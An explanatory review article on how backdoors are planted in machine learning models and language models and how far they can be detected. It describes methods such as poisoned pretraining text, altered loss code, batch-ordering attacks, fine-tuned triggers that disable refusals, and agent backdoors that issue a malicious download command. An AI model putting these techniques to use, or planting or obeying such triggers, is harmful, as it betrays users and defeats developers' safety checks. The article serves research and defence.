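# Backdoors in machine learning models: how they are planted and how far they can be detected

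## What a model backdoor is and the three ways to plant one

A model backdoor is a hidden behaviour, deliberately planted in a machine learning model, that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern in the input, such as a sticker on a photographed road sign or a rare word in an email, or a condition in the model's environment, such as the date. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as similar models, so ordinary testing gives users no reason to suspect it. Many researchers call a backdoor a trojan. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017, when the BadNets experiments planted one in a traffic sign classifier, and now covers malware detectors, simulated robots and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

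The target behaviour is what the adversary wants the model to do when the trigger appears. In an image classifier, this is usually one fixed wrong answer. Language models allow more variety. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) worked with models that drop their safety training, refuse harmless requests, or give dangerous medical advice when the prompt names a certain country. One of their models is useless until the user supplies a password.

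### Weights, training and checkpoints

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is the fixed procedure for combining those weights with an input to produce an output. A small classifier may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model may have billions.

To set the weights, the developer starts from random values, runs the model on examples with known right answers, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent then reduces the loss. For each weight, it computes whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, shifts the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over many examples.

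The developer saves the resulting weights in a file called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model or train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from random values, so most organisations start with someone else's checkpoint, downloaded from a public hub such as Hugging Face.

### A backdoor in three weights

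A spam filter small enough to work out by hand shows the whole mechanism. It gives each mail a score and blocks anything above 1:

score = 2 × (suspicious links) − 1 × (known sender)

A mail with three suspicious links from a stranger scores 6, and the filter blocks it. Now suppose the filter has a third weight, −20, attached to a rare word that almost nobody uses:

score = 2 × (suspicious links) − 1 × (known sender) − 20 × (rare word)

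The same mail with the word in it scores 6 − 20 = −14 and passes. A mail without the word has a zero in the third place, so the −20 doesn't change its score. The word is the trigger, letting spam through is the target behaviour, and any mail without the word is a clean input.

Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the target behaviour. In notation close to that of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*:

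clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

Here f is the model, x is a test input, y is its correct answer, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and t is the answer the adversary wants. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) excludes inputs whose correct answer is already t from the second count. For the spam filter, this means counting only spam, because legitimate mail passes with or without the trigger word.

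The filter's clean accuracy is unchanged. Its attack success rate is high but below 100%, because the word takes off only 20 points. A stranger's mail with ten links ends at 0 and passes, but one with eleven links ends at 2 and the filter still blocks it. If three in every hundred spam mails are strangers' mails with more than ten links, the attack success rate is 97%.

In a real network the same weights serve both purposes, and a change that helps one can hurt the other. The adversary's aim therefore has two parts, which Mahmoud and colleagues write as a single quantity to minimise:

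L_clean(θ) + λ × L_trigger(θ)

θ stands for all the weights together. L_clean is the loss on clean inputs, measured against the right answers, and L_trigger is the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the answers the adversary wants. The number λ sets how much the second part counts. At zero this is honest training. If λ is very large, the model may start to sacrifice its ordinary work, which is what gives a clumsy backdoor away.

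Guo and colleagues point out that a developer who unknowingly trains on data containing planted examples minimises both parts of this formula with an ordinary loss function, because the total loss is a sum over the clean examples plus a sum over the planted ones. The adversary therefore doesn't need to add the formula to anyone's code. The number of planted examples determines λ. If they make up a fraction α of the data, and each part is an average, λ is α/(1 − α), or about 0.01 when one example in a hundred is planted.

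*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds a further term for an adversary who alters a finished model, the distance between the old and new weights. Keeping this distance small makes the change harder to notice for anyone who compares the two.

### Who can touch a model on its way to use

An attacker can start planting a backdoor before the model exists, by tampering with its training data. Developers gather this data from web pages, volunteers, customers and data vendors, and any of these sources can introduce malicious material. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a cheap way to do this in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to find and remove backdoors. Large data sets often consist of links to material on many separate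 domains. Some of those domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what the next developer downloads from it. Attackers who only supply data have little control over how it is used. In the scenario of *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), a group of contributors controls a small set of conversation records, but the developer decides which data to use and how to train, and the contributors never see the model's weights.

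Fewer people can plant a backdoor during training, but those who can have much more power. They include the developer's staff, any cloud company hired to do the training, and people who may never have heard of the project, such as the writers of shared software libraries. According to Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, these writers see neither the data nor the architecture, but a tampered library could reach more victims than any other kind of attack. Federated learning also gives attackers an opening, because many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server that cannot inspect that data.

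Once the checkpoint exists, anyone who can download it can alter a copy. The TrojAI teams' standard example was an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) starts from the same situation but has an LLM agent edit the weights. It also covers an intruder or insider who alters the copy a company is already running. Such access is plausible. Reese and colleagues cite security researchers at Wiz who got into other people's private models on Hugging Face by exploiting weak separation between customers.

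At deployment, the last stage, a backdoor can be planted by the people who run the servers or those who write the compiler that turns the model into machine code. An unprivileged program on the same server may also be able to plant one. Gao and colleagues describe attacks that flip bits in the memory that holds the weights. No check of the stored file can catch these attacks, because the file never changes. Abbasi and colleagues cite work in which flipping a single bit was enough.

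To activate a planted backdoor, the trigger has to reach the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks that only backdoor attacks need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This is true when the trigger is a sticker or a rare word, which someone has to put in the input, but not when it is something like the current year, which occurs without anyone's help.

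### The three routes

There are three ways to plant a backdoor, distinguished by the access they need. An adversary with access to the training process can tamper with it so that the resulting model contains a backdoor. An adversary with a finished checkpoint and some computing power can fine-tune a backdoor into it without the original training data. An adversary who can write to the checkpoint, or to the structure and code around it, can insert a backdoor directly, without any training.

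Reese and colleagues instead sort backdoors by whether the adversary changes the data, weights or architecture. Sorting by access separates models fine-tuned from a public checkpoint from models trained from random values, which they group together. An inspector can subtract the checkpoint's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, but a model trained from random values has no known ancestor to compare it with. In the TrojAI tests, methods that study the weights worked much better on the fine-tuned models.

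Data poisoning is a weaker form of access, in which the adversary changes only the examples a model learns from. The adversary can use it in either of the routes that involve training. A spam filter, for example, may learn from planted emails during its original training run or during later fine-tuning, depending on when they arrive. The adversary may not even control the labels. A spammer with enough accounts can set them if the filter learns from users who press a "not spam" button, but controls only the text if the company's staff label the emails.

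The spam filter can get its −20 by any of the three.

*Tampering with training.* The adversary gets mails labelled as honest into the training data, each containing the rare word and ten suspicious links. Once the link weight has reached 2, these mails score 20 and the loss on them is large. Gradient descent then lowers the link weight and the word's weight, because both contributed to the error. Ordinary spam pushes the link weight back up, but no clean mail contains the word, so its weight keeps falling until the planted mails score 1 or less. That happens at a weight of −19, and a slightly longer run ends near −20. An adversary who controls the whole training process can skip the planted mails and write the second part of the objective into the loss.

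In *fine-tuning*, the adversary takes a finished filter, with weights 2, −1 and 0, and trains it further on a small set of mails, some clean and some with the word. The filter already classifies the clean mails correctly, so they add little to the loss and mostly hold the first two weights in place, while nearly all the change is in the word's weight.

*Direct edit.* The adversary opens the file and replaces the 0 with −20. This requires only the calculation above, which shows that the weight must be −19 or lower for mail with ten links to pass. A structural backdoor leaves the weights alone. The adversary instead adds a line to the program that runs the filter so that any mail with the word passes, and anyone who inspects the weights still finds 2, −1 and 0.

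In their 2022 survey of the field, Guo and colleagues set aside direct changes to the weights as one of the less common scenarios. Such edits have since become more common. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) attributes this to the fact that an edit needs only a handful of examples and little computing, while poisoning needs many examples and a training run. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether a general-purpose LLM can produce the edit from a plain-language request, with no examples.

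Researchers agree less about which backdoors last. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that later fine-tuning easily overwrites a backdoor planted through poisoned data, while one planted by altering the weights directly survives. But Reese and colleagues also describe experiments in which backdoors planted during training survived later safety training intact, so the attacker's level of access is probably not the only thing that determines whether a backdoor lasts.

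### Why three weights are easy and billions are hard

Anyone who opens the filter's file will notice the −20, because the file has only three numbers and each has a name. A large network has far more numbers, and they aren't labelled this way. In a language model, a single weight does not stand for a word, and each behaviour comes from a great many weights acting together. If the same −20 were spread evenly over a million weights that each add their share to the score, each weight would change by only 0.00002.

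A backdoor is also easier to hide in a network much larger than its task requires. Reese and colleagues explain that such a network has many weights the task hardly uses. A backdoor can sit among them, where its traces look like normal variation in unimportant weights. When a hard task uses most of the network's capacity, a backdoor has less space and tends to stand out more.

Even in the small filter, though, the −20 weight doesn't prove malicious intent. A company might have good reasons to give the code name of an internal project a weight like that. The TrojAI teams had a similar problem throughout their programme, with detectors repeatedly flagging models that were merely bad at recognising some category.

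What an inspector can find depends first on their access to the model. A black-box inspector sees only the inputs and outputs, as does anyone who rents a model over the internet. A white-box inspector also has full access to the weights and architecture, but not necessarily to the training data, which people who download a checkpoint usually don't have. A black-box inspector of the spam filter could find a one-word trigger by pasting each word of a 50,000-word dictionary into a spam mail, one at a time. A two-word trigger would mean trying up to about 1.25 billion pairs, and a three-word trigger about 20 trillion combinations. A white-box inspector would only have to read three numbers. This advantage shrinks a great deal with a large network, for the reasons above, but an inspector with the weights can still compute in which direction to change an input instead of guessing.

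### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. For example, a spammer who works out that a filter counts links might write the web address out in words. In Wu and colleagues' formulas, an adversary finds an adversarial example by searching over inputs while the model's weights stay fixed, but plants a backdoor by changing the weights.

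Backdoors and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart in practice. Some adversarial patterns work on nearly any input, as a trigger does. Gao and colleagues call these "ghost" backdoors, which exist in clean models. They say that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas an adversarial pattern depends on the model, and that triggers usually succeed far more often. These differences don't help much when all one has is a suspicious pattern that fools a model, which is why the TrojAI teams tried to train their test models to resist adversarial examples.

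Prompt injection is specific to language models. Somebody hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and an assistant that reads the text carries it out. Like a trigger, the hidden text sets off bad behaviour, but it exploits the model's general readiness to follow instructions, which its developer put there on purpose. NIST therefore lists prompt injection separately from poisoning. In principle, a user can tell a trigger from a prompt injection or an adversarial example by feeding the same input to a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering, though few users have such a copy. A prompt injection or an adversarial example will normally still work on the earlier copy, while a trigger will do nothing.

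Malware in a model file is different from a backdoor in the model's weights. Some file formats can carry program code that runs as soon as the model is loaded, and criminals have uploaded such files to public hubs. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) distinguishes between what happens when a model is loaded and what happens when it is used. File scanners look for code that runs at loading, and formats that hold only numbers keep it out. Neither stops a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are themselves numbers.

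Ordinary data poisoning needs no trigger either. NIST describes large campaigns around 2016 in which spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's filter so that other malicious mail would get through. Such damage tends to show up in a filter's accuracy, which a backdoor leaves unchanged.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Most of what researchers know about backdoors comes from controlled experiments in which they plant one themselves. Because they know the trigger, they can measure clean accuracy and attack success rate exactly, and determine whether a given planting method works, what access and effort it takes, and whether the backdoor survives later changes to the model. They cannot learn from these experiments how often anyone plants backdoors outside a laboratory.

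To test a detection method, organisers prepare a mix of clean and backdoored models, withhold which are which, and count how many the method classifies correctly. TrojAI built 19,264 models for this purpose, about half of them with backdoors. The scores may not hold for kinds of backdoor outside the set, which an attacker could use.

Some mathematical proofs establish that a backdoor can be undetectable in a formal sense. Such proofs can cover every possible detector, including those not yet invented, but they hold only for particular constructions and under explicit assumptions. Applying them to real models therefore requires checking how closely the models match those constructions and assumptions.

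The only evidence on whether backdoors are in use comes from examining public and deployed models. By January 2026 the TrojAI teams had run their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on any widely used system. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", but they warn against taking comfort from this. Their warning is justified because the detectors miss some of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them.

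## Experiments that tamper with the training process

### BadNets and the dishonest trainer

In 2017, training an image classifier could take weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud company to do it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what a dishonest company could do without the user noticing. In their scenario, the user sends the company an architecture and training data, receives the trained weights, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on examples the company has never seen. The company can change the data, the labels, the training settings or even the finished weights, but not the architecture, because the user specified it.

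A trainer who was free to choose the architecture could add a second network that recognises the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a network designed for one task could also learn to respond to the trigger, without any change to its architecture.

BadNets tested backdoors on a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal image. The researchers added triggered copies of some training images, gave the copies wrong labels, and trained the network on everything. They did this for all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images and raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network had to read every triggered digit as the next one up. This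 worked on more than 99% of images, and the network made slightly fewer mistakes on clean digits than one trained only on clean data. The poisoning was heavy by later standards, since the triggered copies made up at least a tenth of the training images.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, and a user who checked each kind of sign separately could have noticed the drop. Gu and colleagues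 also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The next experiment simulated a user who downloads the American network and adapts it to recognize five groups of Swedish signs. The user retrains the last three layers on clean Swedish images and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
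|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network with amplified trigger neurons | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The trigger now lowered the network's accuracy by 13 points, and Gu and colleagues did not measure whether it still produced any particular wrong answer. The 25-point drop in the paper's summary comes from the last row. For that result, they found the neurons in the American network that fired only when the trigger was present, and scaled up the weights feeding them before the user downloaded the model. This direct weight edit also lowered accuracy on clean signs. The user's method helped the attacker too, because it left the layers containing those neurons unchanged.

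### A second objective in the loss code

An attacker who writes a software library can tamper with training without being hired as the trainer, as the BadNets attacker must be. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss. This attacker knows roughly what the code is for, such as classifying photographs, but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

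Honest loss code runs the model on a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the labels and returns a number. The altered code does the same, then copies some of the examples, adds the trigger, and replaces the labels with the answers the attacker wants. It computes a loss on these copies as well and returns the usual two-part objective of a backdoor, with a weight on each part:

loss = α₀ × L_clean + α₁ × L_trigger

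The rest of the training program minimises this sum as it would any other loss. The triggered copies exist only briefly in memory, so the data on disk stays clean.

The difficulty is choosing the two weights in the sum. An attacker who runs the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker cannot, and the right balance depends on data and a model the attacker will never see. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this with a method from multi-task learning, the study of how to train one model for several jobs. During training, the code computes a separate gradient for each loss and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

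minimise ‖α₀∇L_clean + α₁∇L_trigger‖², where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither is negative

Suppose the two gradients are at right angles and the clean one is three times as long. The shortest combination gives the clean gradient a weight of 0.1 and the triggered one a weight of 0.9, and a small step opposite to this combination reduces both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the clean loss would fall nine times as fast as the triggered loss, and the model might never learn the backdoor.

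In tests on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories, a network trained from random values had 65.3% accuracy on clean photographs with or without the backdoor. With the backdoor, it labelled 99% of triggered photographs as hens. In a network that started from an existing checkpoint, changing a single pixel triggered the backdoor at the same rate, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

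The method also planted more complex behaviours. A network that read two-digit numbers added the digits when it received one trigger and multiplied them when it received another, and was right about 95% of the time. A network that counted faces in photographs could be switched to identifying four particular people, though with only 62% accuracy. When a film review named a certain director, a classifier rated it positive 98% of the time, whatever the review said about the film, so any reviewer could trigger this backdoor without knowing it existed.

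### Clean examples that imitate poisoned ones

Computing the gradient over a whole data set at every training step would take too long, so developers compute it over a small random batch instead. On average, the gradient of a batch equals the gradient of the whole set, but the gradient of any one batch can be very different. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) used this variation to plant backdoors without altering a single image or label, with an attacker who controls only which examples the model receives and when.

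The attack works because a batch's gradient is an average over its examples, and very different examples can have nearly the same average. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of triggered, mislabelled images would produce, then looks for a batch of genuine images that comes close to it:

minimise ‖∇L(triggered batch) − ∇L(genuine batch)‖ over batches of genuine images

There are too many possible batches to search them all, so Shumailov and colleagues drew many at random and used the one that best matched the poisoned batch. Training on this batch moves the model's weights almost as the poisoned batch would have. A handful of such batches was usually enough to plant the backdoor.

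An attacker can't plant a backdoor in a spam filter that gives each word its own weight just by choosing which genuine emails it trains on. If no genuine email contains the trigger word, that word's weight won't change. Image networks are more vulnerable because the weights that respond to a trigger also respond to ordinary pictures.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. Shumailov and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where an untampered network gives the attacker's answer about 10% of the time by chance. With a very conspicuous flag-like pattern across the whole image, an attacker with access to the model reached an attack success rate of 91%, compared with more than 99% for ordinary data poisoning. An attacker without that access, who trained a substitute model on the same batches to estimate the gradients, reached 68%. Both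 rates varied widely with the target category. With a pattern of nine white lines, the best rates were only 34% with access and 18% without. Clean accuracy stayed close to normal with both triggers.

Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors by letting some examples repeat and others drop out, which doesn't quite fit the paper's description of its attacks as changing only the order of the data. They used reordering alone, with the model still receiving every example once per pass, to damage the model's general accuracy.

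### A few hundred documents among billions of words

In pretraining, the first stage of training, large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from the public web, so outsiders can add to it by publishing online. Earlier experiments let the attacker control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so that share soon becomes more than an attacker could realistically write.

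Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned training data matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

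The backdoor was meant to make the model produce harmless gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other behaviours appear only once a model has learned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is hard to predict from those before it, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

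With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to plant the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 0.0035% for the smallest model. The larger model therefore learned the backdoor equally well from a share more than 20 times smaller.

Clean text does not necessarily dilute the poison. In the spam filter, clean mails did not change the trigger word's weight, so adding more of them would have no effect. The comparison is imperfect because a language model shares its weights among many tasks. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, but the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean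 text alone.

Anthropic, which took part in the work, describes the result as a finding about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in their tests was much smaller than the leading models, and that a backdoor producing gibberish is little evidence about a behaviour such as stealing data.

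Attackers also have to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's web pages. In a large public web crawl, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplied together, these rates give each attempt about a 0.13% chance of success. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is feasible for an automated commenting program.

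### From gibberish to commands

A year after the experiments with gibberish, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a dangerous behaviour in working agents. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. When the trigger was present, the agent was meant to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one memorised command gives lasting control.

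Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. They also compared two styles of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and responds with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as changelogs and forum answers, and stated the connection between trigger and command as fact.

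The prose worked far better than the imitation conversations. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on the prose issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. This is the paper's headline figure, and it is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. The rate per attempt, which is closer to the usual meaning of attack success rate, was 50.9% for the prose and 0.1% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact.

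The rare string was a much weaker trigger. Even with the prose documents, the agents issued the command in only 1.8% of attempts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of unpoisoned models.

The backdoor barely showed after pretraining, appeared once the model had learned the format of an agent's conversations, and changed little in the remaining training stages. Chance also had a large effect, as three training runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same file-path attack finished with scores between 24% and 84% on the 32-attempt measure.

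These results required far more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues used. A share of 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also planted only 250 documents in five runs covering all three model sizes and both triggers, and the agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual attempts.

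The five failures don't refute the earlier finding, because the target behaviour was more complex and the backdoor also had to survive several further stages of training. They also don't show that a constant number of documents would be enough for commands. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success on the 32-attempt measure was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models, which were trained on progressively more text. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

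*SilentCall* (2026) provides the best evidence that planting a backdoor in an agent depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. It planted backdoors by fine-tuning an already trained 4-billion-parameter model. Of its 161 runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up nearly half the data, and success became common at around 1,000. Near the threshold, the random starting point determined whether a run succeeded.

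The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that they were throughout and expect the same of commercial models, but trained nothing above 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues poisoned models with text meant to make them favour one company over a rival. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This bias had no trigger, and ordinary training may weaken it more easily than it would a backdoor. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of poison has more effect on larger models.

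### Access needed and traces left

| Attack | Access needed | Where the trace is |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest trainer (Gu and colleagues) | The whole training run | The returned weights, and data on the trainer's own machines |
| Altered loss code (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | One part of the training code | The code, and extra computation during the run |
| Chosen batches (Shumailov and colleagues) | The software or hardware that supplies the data | A record of which examples went into each batch |
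| Poisoned pretraining text (Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues) | The ability to publish text that developers collect | The training text |

Altered loss code is visible to anyone who reads it. But in the three popular libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the automated tests checked only that the loss had the right format, not that its value was correct. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but users will notice only if they know how much a normal run uses on the same equipment. As a better check, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose that an expert approve the full list of operations leading from the input to the loss, and that the training program compare each step with this list. This check fails if the attacker can also change the list.

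Inspecting the training data can't reveal the altered loss code or the chosen batches, because every stored example is genuine. To detect the chosen batches, a developer needs a log of the examples the model received. Repeated and missing examples would be visible there unless the attacker also controls the logging. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the random numbers that select the batches came from. This may not be enough, since theorists have proved that for some kinds of model an attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering with the training randomness alone.

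Poisoned pretraining text leaves evidence in the data, but that evidence is hard to find. Hu and colleagues' documents read like normal technical writing, and a path containing a company's name is not unusual. In Graf and colleagues' simulations, the standard filters removed planted comments only slightly more often than real ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, but about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language remained. Hu and colleagues therefore put more trust in checking an agent's commands before they run, because the harmful command has to appear there whatever the trigger.

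Repeating the training run helps against some of these attacks. If a user hires a second, honest trainer, or draws the batches with trusted software, the new model should not have the backdoor. Comparing the two models' weights would prove little, because honest runs on graphics processors also differ from one another. The user would have to compare how the models behave, which is hard without knowing the trigger. If the attack used altered loss code or poisoned text, a rerun would probably plant the backdoor again unless the developer first replaced the code or cleaned the text. Reruns are also expensive. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model, which is tiny by commercial standards, took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors.

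## Experiments that fine-tune a finished model

To fine-tune a backdoor into a finished model, an attacker needs a copy of the weights, some examples and modest computing power, but not control of the original training. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, far less hardware than Hu and colleagues needed for pretraining.

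Some attackers don't need access to the weights. Companies that fine-tune a model often buy or commission their examples, so a contractor or annotator can add poisoned ones to the training set. Other companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and can use the resulting model but never sees its weights.

### Early attacks on downloaded models

Retraining a downloaded model on triggered inputs alone would soon ruin its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so an attacker without the training data needs a substitute for the clean examples. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, generated substitutes from the model. For each answer an image network could give, they took a bland starting image and adjusted its pixels until the network gave that answer with high confidence. Including these images in the retraining preserved the network's normal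 behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also derived the trigger from the network, whereas the BadNets attacker picks a pattern and trains the network to respond to it. They chose a few neurons inside the network and searched for a small patch of pixels that activated them strongly. Retraining then only had to connect those neurons to the target answer, so the earlier layers could stay as they were. In five applications, including face recognition and simulated driving, the trigger worked nearly every time and accuracy on clean inputs changed little.

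A victim may fine-tune the model again after downloading it, which can weaken the backdoor, as happened with the Swedish traffic signs in BadNets. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tried to prevent this in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. Their idea starts from what one small step of the victim's training does to the loss on triggered inputs:

change in L_trigger ≈ −η × (∇L_trigger · ∇L_victim)

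Here η is the size of the step, L_victim is the loss the victim minimises, and the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the victim's training happens to strengthen the backdoor. If it is negative, every step damages it. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for negative values while planting the backdoor:

L_trigger(θ) + λ × max(0, −∇L_trigger · ∇L_victim)

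In the spam filter, such a conflict arises if the backdoor relies partly on a lower link weight, because fine-tuning on the victim's ordinary spam raises that weight again. There is no such conflict if the backdoor relies only on the rare word's weight.

The attacker has to guess the victim's gradient. Kurita and colleagues tested attackers with the victim's data and attackers with only a similar data set, on classifiers for film reviews, offensive language and spam. They combined the penalty with a direct edit to the numbers that represent the trigger words, and found that backdoors could survive fine-tuning even when the attacker knew little about the victim's data or training settings. But the formula describes only one small step, so it guarantees nothing about a long training run.

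### Fifty examples that switch off refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and many recent attacks plant a trigger that switches off these refusals. An attack may need few poisoned examples. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples let a trigger phrase control a model's answers on many tasks.

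Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, needed about half as many, and none of their examples contained a harmful answer. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, mostly ordinary instructions. Between 5 and 250 of these were harmful requests with one extra word at the end, and the answer to each was just "Sure". An equal number of harmful requests without the extra word were paired with a normal refusal.

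Tan and colleagues then tried 100 new harmful requests that the original model had refused. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters began nearly every answer to a triggered request with "Sure", and 60% to 80% of the time they then gave the harmful answer. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer less than 15% of the time. The threshold barely changed with the size of the model or the data set, much as Souly and colleagues found for pretraining.

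Since the fine-tuning examples contained no harmful answers, the models must already have been able to write them. They learned from the examples when to stop refusing. This probably explains why so few examples were enough.

GPT-3.5, which Tan and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, also learned to answer "Sure" almost every time, but ended its response there. They suggest that its stronger safety training let it learn to agree without learning to answer, but this is a guess, because OpenAI's service also chose its own training settings. In another version, they added the trigger to harmless requests and included no harmful ones in the data. The "Sure" response then took about 150 poisoned examples to become reliable. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to roughly 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without the trigger.

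A filter that looks for harmful text in the answers will find nothing in such a data set. But dozens of unrelated requests with the same one-word answer are a visible pattern, and Tan and colleagues recommend searching for it. They add that repeated words would be harder to spot if an attacker used several triggers.

### A trigger in the model's own answer

Some safeguards look for odd words in what users type. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor whose trigger is the word "dormant" in the model's own previous answer, not in the user's input. When a user asks an innocent question about volcanoes or unused bank accounts, the model naturally writes the word. If the user's next request is harmful, the model answers it instead of refusing.

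At the lowest poisoning level, 50 of 1,000 training conversations contained both the trigger word and a harmful answer. Matching conversations without the trigger word ended in a refusal, so the model learned to respond to the word and not to the harmful request. The attack succeeded 84% to 100% of the time across four models.

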